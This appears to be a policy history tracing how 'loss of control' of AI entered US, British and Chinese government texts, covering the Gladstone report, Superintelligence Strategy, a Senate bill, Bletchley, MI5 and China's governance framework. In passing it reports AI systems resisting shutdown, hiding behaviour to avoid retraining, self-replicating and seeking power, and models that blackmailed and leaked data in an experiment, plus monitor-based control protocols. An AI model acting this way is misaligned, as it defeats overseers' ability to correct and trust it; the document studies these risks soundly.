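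The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. A commander is responsible for an operation and cannot easily plan it around a tool that may stop for reasons a company chose. Voters can remove the government the commander serves, but not a supplier's board. In Anthropic's defense, it stated its limits openly, unlike a saboteur, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. Unlawful orders are a further concern, because "any lawful use" still requires someone to decide what is lawful, and a model that never refuses leaves that decision to the person giving the order, whereas a human subordinate provides a second opinion.

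Trump sided with the commander in his June memorandum, which tells agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum could make it harder to stop a misaligned system, because the developer may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw and will take longer to respond if it needs the government's approval to withdraw a model.

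The same memorandum has the most promising language on misalignment in any of these military rules. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor and correct what a system does, and steerable, meaning people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment. The White House also told agencies to prioritise research on both. The use of these terms in a document about the chain of command might suggest that military ideas of control helped officials see the problem.

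The timing suggests a simpler explanation, since the memorandum came three months after the ban on Anthropic. The threat to control that it describes most specifically is a supplier or an enemy interfering with a system. Its definition of responding to an AI incident covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and attacks, but might not cover a model that performs well while pursuing the wrong goal.

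### Law, training, punishment and loyalty

Command is the older model of control that fits AI agents most naturally, because a company that tells an agent to "sort out the billing backlog" delegates much as a commander does. Commanders can delegate so much because they have several ways to influence what subordinates do when nobody is watching.

| What commanders rely on | How it works on a soldier | Nearest counterpart for an AI system | Where the counterpart falls short |
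|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders, and courts can try them | Laws and contracts that bind developers and operators | The system itself has no legal duties |
| Training | Drill builds habits that last under stress | Training on examples and rewards | The same good results can come from different goals, as with the coin agent |
| Punishment | Prison or a ruined career deters | Retraining or deletion | A system that expected to be retrained might hide its behaviour |
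| Loyalty | Attachment to comrades, unit and country | Values that developers try to instil | Nobody has a reliable way to check that the system holds them |

Human armies do not fully solve these problems either. Some spies pass background checks, and frightened soldiers sometimes forget their training. Unlike generals, AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent through the same simulated crisis, record everything they do, and return to an earlier version if they dislike the result. If the agent's goals are roughly right and it only makes mistakes, these abilities may make it easier to manage than a human subordinate.

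Tests help less if the agent can tell them from real work. An army promotes people gradually, and trusts a colonel partly because he has behaved well for twenty years, often against his own interests. A company could likewise give an agent small permissions first and larger ones later. But a misaligned agent might find it easy to behave well while its permissions were small.

Accountability is the part of command that carries over most easily, because it applies to people. It can affect a machine only through their decisions. Under the June memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use of AI at every level. The prospect of blame may lead a commander to demand better tests, keep a person watching, or refuse to deploy a system he does not understand, but only if he has a choice. An officer who is ordered to use a system and has a minute to overrule it is in much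 the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

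## The State Department's commissioned report of 2024

In October 2022 the US State Department asked for bids to write a report on the risks of advanced AI. The request came from its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The report it commissioned named loss of control as one of the two main dangers of AI.

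### How the report came about

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract. Two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founded the company with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon. The brothers told VentureBeat that they became seriously worried in 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 convinced them that AI would keep improving as developers made models larger. They left their AI start-up and began briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

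According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found the nonproliferation bureau, whose mandate includes risks from emerging technologies. It wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

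This account comes from people who sell briefings. Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, gave it some support when he said that Gladstone AI had prepared the department's leaders well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But his statement appeared in a Gladstone AI press release, so it isn't independent evidence.

The research took thirteen months and involved more than 200 people, including government officials and staff at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

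### "Misaligned" and "loss of control"

Gladstone's description of the commission, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, refers to the risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI". The report's two categories of risk are "weaponization" and "loss of control". The report seems to have swapped "misaligned", a researcher's word, for a phrase that security officials would find easier to accept.

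There is little evidence that they did so deliberately. The Harris brothers gave no reason for the wording in their interviews with TIME, VentureBeat and GZERO, and did not mention a change. Gladstone says it completed the work in February 2024, so the company was using both wordings that year. VentureBeat reports that the brothers were teaching officials about "weaponization and loss of control" a year before ChatGPT, which would put the phrase before the commission. But a journalist who had just read the report may have supplied those words. The text of the tender would show which term the department used, but TIME does not quote it.

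A simpler explanation is that "misalignment" refers to a cause and "loss of control" to its result. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) defines loss of control "due to AGI alignment failure" as a possible failure in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The report uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that outperforms people across all economically and strategically important work. It also uses the word "alignment" when discussing remedies, and asks the government to pay for alignment research. Harris, Harris and Beall would hardly have kept the word if they thought it put officials off.

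The report's sources also suggest that the phrase comes from AI research. The report says AI companies fear they could "lose control" of their own systems, and cites an OpenAI announcement about alignment research and Anthropic's policy on when to restrict its models. The executive summary does not trace the phrase to aviation, control engineering or the custody of warheads.

### Comparisons with weapons of mass destruction

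Harris and colleagues do rely heavily on comparisons with nuclear weapons for other purposes. They call the risks of advanced AI "WMD-like" and also "WMD-enabling", because AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They warn that AGI could destabilise global security much as nuclear weapons did, and that an arms race could lead to accidents on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

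These comparisons concern how much harm AI could do and how it might spread. The report does not compare a misaligned system to a warhead that goes off without an order, although the nuclear concept of negative control offers an obvious parallel. It classes the theft of a model as weaponisation rather than loss of control, whereas in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, "loss of control" meant that an enemy had taken over the system. An official who read the Gladstone definition closely would not have mistaken the risk for hacking.

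A nonproliferation official might still have understood the phrase differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks radioactive material that is "out of regulatory control", such as lost or stolen material, and the remedy is to find it and lock it up again.

The report also borrowed some of its methods from security work. One is "defence in depth", which means using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. Another is a proposed system of indications and warning for AI incidents, in which analysts list the signs of a coming threat in advance and watch for them.

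Harris and colleagues' "AI breakout timeline" resembles a measure that nuclear analysts use, the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is the time someone would need to train from scratch a model equal to the best existing one. They give the example of rules that would keep this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, someone who doubled their chips would need only nine months, which helps explain why Harris and colleagues want controls on the chip supply.

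A long breakout time gives governments more warning that somebody else is building a dangerous model, but operators get no more time to stop a model that is already running. Delay in stopping a running model is the kind that shrinks the recoverable set in control theory.

### What Gladstone proposed and how the department responded

The proposals fall into five "lines of effort":

| Aim | Main measures |
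|---|---|
| Stabilise AI development | A government observatory, interim rules for developers and controls on the chip supply |
| Prepare for incidents | Training for officials, indications and warning, and contingency plans |
| Make AI safer | Public money for safety and alignment research, and technical standards |
| Regulate permanently | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers |
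| Cooperate abroad | New international law, an International AI Agency and shared controls on the supply chain |

The report's most contentious ideas were to outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of computing power and to consider banning the publication of powerful models' inner workings, possibly with prison for offenders. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. A reply to Mowshowitz in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), written as if from the report's authors, says the specific thresholds were only examples.

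Outside readers had mixed reactions. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who already agreed with Gladstone on most points, thought that the report would not convince an informed sceptic, but that its government-backed format might help newcomers take the argument seriously. If so, the State Department's backing may have influenced them more than the phrase "loss of control" did.

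The report opens with a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the US government. An official repeated this to CNN (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). The department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors, the decision the report was supposed to inform.

The contract shows that one bureau thought the question was worth $250,000 and staff time, which is better evidence of interest than a mention in a speech. But agencies commission studies partly because they have not made up their minds, and nothing the department has said publicly shows that it accepted Gladstone's answer.

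### National security policy under Biden and Trump

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had more authority than the Gladstone report because it gave orders to agencies. Its opening sections on policy and objectives warn that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if systems lack sufficient protections, but they do not use the phrase "loss of control". In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called this warning significant, since much of the memorandum was about the danger of falling behind competitors.

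The warning could cover misalignment, but it could equally cover a faulty sensor or a badly trained operator. The memorandum also told the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether new models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. Such behaviour is closer to the fear behind "loss of control", and the order shows that an administration can require relevant tests without using the phrase.

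The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, among the plan's priorities. The plan also calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead research on AI control and on robustness against attack. The passage on this research does not mention "loss of control". Its argument is that models are hard to use in defence because developers' poor understanding of them makes their behaviour hard to predict.

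AI researchers often use "AI control" to mean safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned and trying to get around them. The plan does not define the term. Its argument about defence is closer to positive control, since it concerns whether a system will work when the armed forces need it. Research on either kind of control might help with misalignment, but support for that research does not show that the White House was worried about a system escaping.

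### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written outside the government, makes the fullest use of older ideas. It lists loss of control as one of three threats to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

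They describe three ways to lose control:

- Companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer afford to switch it off.
- Somebody deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards.
- AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow.

The last of these is largely a problem of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold overall speedup from automation would fit a decade of research progress into a year. If overseers then took a month to review a new system, research would meanwhile advance as much as it used to in ten months. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control if they let this process run at full speed.

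The report takes its remedy from safety engineering. It argues that control has to be a continual process because no single solution can anticipate every way a system might fail. This idea is close to the feedback loops of control theory and to Leveson's work on accidents, and it is the clearest case among these American texts of an older meaning of control applied to misbehaving AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues' best-known comparison is with nuclear deterrence. A country racing to build superintelligence might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project in either case, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In this argument, loss of control is a reason for one state to attack another's data centres. The comparison is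 about how states deter each other and has little to do with how a crew keeps a warhead safe.

Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this limit and want a similar one for AI, but they worry that officials who fear losing a race might accept a risk above 10 per cent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Unlike AI developers, the Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate their risk from known physics.

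### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme, some of it classified, before releasing a model. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

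The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any of seven cases, including those in which an AI system breaks its operators' rules, acts beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Misalignment is therefore one kind of loss of control in the bill, whereas in the Gladstone report it is the cause. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for most of the seven cases.

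How far the meaning had shifted in nineteen months is easiest to see by applying the American definitions to the same cases:

| Case | Harris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives legal advice against its developer's rules | No | No | Yes |
| An agent ignores orders to stop until engineers cut its power | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A country cannot afford to switch off AI systems that still obey it | No | Yes | Probably not |
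| A misaligned system escapes every attempt to contain it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mowshowitz had criticised Gladstone for leaving out cases like the third, in which people hand over control for competitive reasons and no system is misaligned. By 2025 the Harris brothers seem to have widened their account. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, a summary of a podcast with them, includes cases in which people passively give up oversight, and says that a loss of control may be local and reversible.

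The senators would put the testing programme in the Department of Energy, which contains the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. The department also has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience with secret work. Either would be reason enough to choose it, so the choice does not show that the senators saw AI control as a nuclear kind of problem. Their bill does not mention nuclear weapons or the agency, although an earlier Senate bill on AI research at the same department, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, names the agency.

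Eleven days before the senators introduced the bill, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum on advanced AI in the Capitol, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Its subjects included "loss-of-control scenarios", nearly the same term that the bill defines. The forum may have influenced the drafters, but eleven days is a short time to write a bill, and the drafters and the forum's organizers may both have picked up a term already common in Washington.

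Even if the phrase helped persuade the two senators, their support would not show that an agency had accepted it. A June 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, so the Energy Department had no duty to carry it out.

### Why American officials took an interest

The early Gladstone briefings come closest to a natural test of the phrase's effect, because many officials heard much the same message. The brothers say that most of them believed it, and that one bureau acted because it had the authority to. If VentureBeat is right that the brothers were already talking about "loss of control", the phrase was not enough to get the other departments to act. If they were still saying "misaligned AI", the bureau commissioned its report without needing the newer phrase. Either way, the comparison with weapons of mass destruction probably did more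 than the phrase to bring about the commission, since the bureau's job is to deal with such weapons.

GPT-3 may explain the commission, because it prompted the brothers' campaign. ChatGPT came too late to explain it, since OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, after the bureau had asked for bids. ChatGPT may well explain why the report got so much attention in 2024, but it did not necessarily make officials easier to persuade. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that policymakers had consistently taken the risks seriously before ChatGPT, and that the debate became more polarised afterwards.

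Warnings from prominent researchers also came too late to prompt the commission. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and joined other scientists and executives in a public statement on the risk of extinction. Those warnings could have influenced what Gladstone wrote, and they probably made it easier for senators to propose a law in 2025. They seem a more plausible cause of the bill than any association with aircraft or warheads, which the bill does not mention.

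Persistent advocates are another plausible cause. Beall left Gladstone to start a political action committee for AI safety, which launched the day the report came out. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* describes a debate in Washington over how many people in AI security circles belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A fairly small network could have spread the phrase between offices, regardless of what officials took it to mean.

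Competition with China gave officials a strong reason to care about AI, but mostly about who would have the best systems and who might steal them. According to the Center for Humane Technology's summary, worries about loss of control often get pushed aside as soon as China comes up. Jeremie Harris describes people who believe both that AI is uncontrollable and that America must build it faster. An official who holds both beliefs may take the phrase "loss of control" seriously and still decide to speed up.

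## British and Chinese officials, 2023 to 2025

British officials published the phrase "loss of control" four months before Gladstone delivered its report in Washington. The UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper rather than a statement of policy, on 25 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It discussed the risks of the most capable models under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

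### The paper of October 2023

The paper describes two ways of losing control, and the first can make the second easier. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes costly or dangerous. Many people may notice this and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to do so and enough ability to succeed despite people's countermeasures. The disposition might come from a malicious user's instructions or an unintended goal.

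Officials thought organisations were already using mundane misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that lead people to consume more extremist content. They had only early signs of the second route. One companion chatbot had quickly built intimacy with its users, and language models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. No AI system could yet copy itself and persist on the internet unaided, though agents could do some of the tasks involved. The government called this kind of catastrophe "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

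The footnotes to this part of the paper cite AI research. Officials cite a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the claim that reducing human control would help a system achieve many different unintended goals. They cite Richard Ngo and Joseph Carlsmith, who both write on AI safety, for the claim that future systems might act on this. A separate passage about standards mentions aviation and nuclear engineering as industries whose safety practices AI developers might copy. The Institute for Security and Technology's paper divides its sources in the same way.

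Engineers had a chance to influence the text. Eight outside experts commented on a draft, including John McDermid, a professor at the University of York who specialises in the safety of critical systems. The others included Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many of the more dramatic predictions about AI. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for a companion paper on future risks, according to the UK government (2023).

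A third document in the set, on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. British intelligence agencies were therefore helping ministers think about AI two years before the head of MI5 spoke publicly about systems that might escape control.

### The wording agreed at Bletchley

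At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of substantial risks from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the declaration, although the British hosts used it freely. One session was called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found the potential harms from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. The negotiators may have wanted milder wording for the joint text or just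 preferred other words.

"Issues of control" is vague about severity and could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores one instruction to a system that nobody can ever stop. It is clearer about the cause, because it ties control to whether a system does what people intend. An American officer who knew the Pentagon's 2012 phrase about "unauthorized parties" would be unlikely to read the Bletchley wording as a warning about hackers.

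### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave AI's national security and crime risks as the reason for the new name, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

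In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which require a human wrongdoer. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, as saying its focus had been on security "from the start". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained of a pivot from "safety" to "national security".

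Little seems to have changed on misalignment. In a written statement on the day of his letter, Kyle cited Bengio's international report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute also kept two teams on the problem, according to the House of Lords Library. The control team designs procedures to stop AI systems undermining human control. In one, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour by another system and a person then audits it. The alignment team funds research into ways of rewarding the behaviour people want, and looks for methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything a capable system does.

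### What the head of MI5 said

MI5 is Britain's domestic security service. Its director general, Ken McCallum (2025), spoke mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, a speech he gave on 16 October 2025. He then turned to AI, which he called "one last risk", and began with how people use it. Would-be terrorists try to use it for propaganda and weapons research, and hostile states use it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber-attacks. MI5 also uses it, for example to search a large collection of images for one that contains a gun.

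He turned to AI systems as a possible threat in themselves only after this, in about 150 words. He said MI5 had spent a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", but now also had to "scope out the next frontier", by which he meant future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

He committed MI5 to very little. "Scope out" suggests early study, and he said only that the public would expect MI5, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply" about the years ahead. He announced no team, budget or investigation. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) went a little further, reporting that British spies had "begun work on tackling" the risk. His closing "We're on the case" makes that a fair reading, although he had otherwise described only studying and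 thinking about the risk.

McCallum tried not to sound alarmist. He mentioned the danger of hype, said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. He added that AI might never "mean" people harm but could still cause it. This is close to Russell's argument that a machine with the wrong objective needs no malice to resist being switched off. It is also a substantial concession for a spy chief, because much of MI5's work depends on finding out what people intend.

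The most likely older source of his language is MI5's own work. He used no terms from aviation, nuclear weapons or military command, and he did not say "loss of control" or "misalignment". Earlier in the speech he described how Russian intelligence recruits proxies on social media, instructs them through encrypted apps and pays them in cryptocurrency. Near the end he praised his staff for detecting threats that people try hard to conceal. A system that "evades" oversight is much more like these adversaries than like a stalled aircraft, and the comparison includes the possibility of concealment, which engineering comparisons tend to leave out.

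Still, McCallum may have taken the verb from AI researchers. The House of Lords Library, summarising the expert literature, describes "scheming" systems that pursue their goals by evading human oversight. A speechwriter who had read Bengio's report or spoken to someone at the AI Security Institute could have written his sentence without thinking of spies.

Straight after the passage on AI, he discussed MI5's recent difficulties in court. He said that because a secret agency does its best work out of public view, it has an additional duty to meet the highest standards in what it tells judges, and he accepted that MI5 had fallen short. He did not connect this to AI, but judges who have to rely on MI5's account of its own conduct are in a similar position to developers who have to rely on a model's account of what it did. Unlike a model, MI5 has a director who can apologise and officers who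 can be questioned under oath.

### How Parliament received the warning

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum in a question for debate on 8 January 2026 and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate states that MI5's update had included "loss of control" as a potential threat. McCallum had not used the phrase, so the Library's researchers had described his warning with a term already familiar in Westminster.

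The Library drew on AI sources to explain the risk. It distinguished passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising properly, from active loss of control, in which a system undermines them. To illustrate misalignment, it cited an experiment in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information in a fictional company. The researchers had called such models "insider threats" in the title of their paper, borrowing the term from security vetting.

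On 17 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the House of Commons that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The next day the AI Security Institute reported that some capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The Library found that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about whether or when they would.

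More than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban the development of superintelligence. The Labour government had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the time of the briefing. The government commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In July 2025, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear definition of loss of control, which they evidently still lacked.

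### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

On 15 September 2025, a month before McCallum's speech, China's national computer emergency response centre and TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, released version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that the framework is not binding, but they expect regulators to turn it into binding standards fairly quickly, as happened with the labelling of AI-generated content after the first version.

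The framework's account of losing control is more dramatic than anything in the British texts. According to the framework, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humanity for control. The British account does not require self-awareness. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes the framework's passage in Chinese and English.

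Version 1.0 of the regulator's framework, from September 2024, already listed self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). That was two months before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear decisions, so their statement cannot have prompted its inclusion. Version 2.0 gave the scenario more prominence and added some remedies. A new appendix calls for people to keep final decision-making authority at critical stages of AI systems, and the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the regulator's website that the goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" (China Daily).

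Officials also used "loss of control" in the framework for a different danger, in which extremists learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This meaning, in which people misuse knowledge that is no longer controlled, is closer to the American nuclear one, in which an adversary gets hold of a weapon. Developers can reduce the danger from extremists by removing weapons data from a model's training, as the framework proposes, but that would not stop a misaligned system from copying itself.

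The Tsinghua glossary, which the military lawyer Li Qiang wrote that December, is the most direct attempt to connect AI with older meanings of control. Li found no settled definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. He took the meaning of "control" from a dictionary and from a 2024 text on command-and-control technology, according to which control requires assessing something accurately and correcting the process. This describes feedback, though without using the term. He then defined loss of control as either a system's failure to operate as people intended or people's inability to supervise it and intervene effectively. The first part of this definition is broad enough to include even the coin-collecting agent.

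Li also suggested borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A company that trains an AI agent and plans its work would probably have overall control of it. If the agent deleted a customer's files without instructions, the company would not have had effective control of the deletion. The tests could help a court decide who pays for the damage, but they would not help an engineer prevent it.

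### "Secure and controllable"

Chinese officials wanted technology to be "controllable" long before they wrote about AI escaping. China's National Security Law of 2015 calls for core network and information technology to be *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable". Foreign companies complained that in practice this meant buying from Chinese suppliers. A bank could move towards the goal by replacing an American server with a Chinese one. Officials worried that a foreign company or government could spy through the equipment or switch it off, not that the equipment had aims of its own. The Pentagon had similar worries about "unauthorized parties" and later about Anthropic.

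The word moved into AI policy with little change. In its 2017 plan for AI, China's State Council promised "safe, reliable and controllable" development. According to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk by the government research academy CAICT, Xi Jinping asked in October 2023 for improvements in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The 2025 framework repeats the 2017 phrase and adds that China must strictly prevent loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival.

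The Chinese language made this step easy. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so changing one word would not be enough to reproduce Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. *Shikong* ("loss of control") and *kekong* ("controllable") share the character for "control". An official whose job was to keep foreign suppliers out of Chinese banks could therefore read about runaway AI in familiar terms.

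That official might also have misunderstood it. A Chinese-made model running on Chinese chips would be controllable in the older sense but could still be misaligned. Political control is another possible source of confusion. Sheehan and Singer note that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. A regulator with that background might concentrate on a model's political output rather than on its actions on a network, which are the source of the danger.

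### The four tests in Britain and China

The first of the four tests is whether officials cite the older meanings, and there is almost no British evidence that they do. McCallum's speech echoes counter-espionage but makes no explicit comparison. The Chinese citations are clearer, but they come from scholars. Li used command and control and the law of armed groups, three months after the framework came out. Earlier that year, Weng (2025) wrote of a possible "Chernobyl accident" in AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a journal article on safety limits for AI. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, and his comparison is with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Li and Weng show that the older meanings help people explain the risk, but not that any official changed his mind because of one.

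The second test is whether action followed the wording. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the AI taskforce that later became the institute, six months before it published the paper with "loss of control" as a heading. Its advisers may already have used the phrase in private, but the public dates do not suggest that the phrase led to the funding. In China, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks ten days after releasing version 2.0. That standard is meant to cover AI risks in general, so the invitation is little evidence that officials were responding to loss of control in particular.

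Britain comes close to meeting the third test, in which a new name succeeds where an old one failed, because Kyle renamed an institute whose work largely continued. But he replaced "safety" with "security", so if the new name made MI5 readier to work with the institute, that was the effect of the word "security", not "control". The agencies had also been contributing to AI assessments since 2023, before the institute was renamed.

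China is the most important case for this test because its officials described a similar danger in words with a different history. This does not show that the associations of the English phrase were unnecessary, because the two countries did not reach the idea independently. Chinese delegates had agreed to the Bletchley wording almost two years before version 2.0, and the framework's scenario of a system that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power closely follows the international literature on AI safety. The similarity is therefore better evidence for the influence of AI researchers than for that of any vocabulary. It is also possible that "controllable" helped Chinese officials relate an unfamiliar idea to familiar ones, as "loss of control" may have done for American officials.

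Other causes, which the fourth test covers, account for most of the British sequence. McCallum said he raised the subject because AI capabilities "continue to power ahead". By then the government had consulted dozens of experts, hosted a summit and run a testing institute for nearly two years, and he named the institute in the speech. Its researchers could give the agencies test results as well as arguments, which were probably more persuasive than a phrase.

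State testing is a weaker explanation for the passage on losing control in China's framework, which was still calling for a national system to assess AI safety. Expert advisers are the more likely cause. Sheehan and Singer describe a drafting group drawn from government-linked technical bodies, universities, leading laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the drafters build large models and would have followed foreign research on how such models misbehave. The framework also appears to be meant for a domestic audience, since the regulator released it during China's cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. The passage is therefore less likely to have been included to please foreigners. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

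## Analysts who compared AI with aviation, nuclear and defence, 2025–2026

Between November 2025 and June 2026, several research groups that advise governments deliberately compared AI with aircraft or warheads, and they disagreed about how much the comparisons help. British and Chinese officials rarely mentioned either when they wrote about losing control of AI.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research carried out the widest survey in November 2025. They looked in the AI literature for a definition of loss of control that officials could act on, but found none. Writers disagreed about whether the system must be smarter than people, whether people lose "oversight" or "control", and whether they can regain it. Stix and colleagues then looked at other industries in which failures can kill people, to see whether an older definition would work for AI.

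### What the phrase means in six industries

Stix and colleagues collected the meanings below from regulators and government agencies. The right-hand column, which is not from their review, gives a comparable AI failure.

| Industry | What "loss of control" can mean | A comparable AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | An adversary takes over an autonomous or nuclear weapon | A hostile state takes over a military AI agent |
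| Defence | Somebody loses or steals information | An agent emails a secret file to the wrong person |
| Aviation and space | An aircraft leaves its intended flight path | An agent drifts away from its task |
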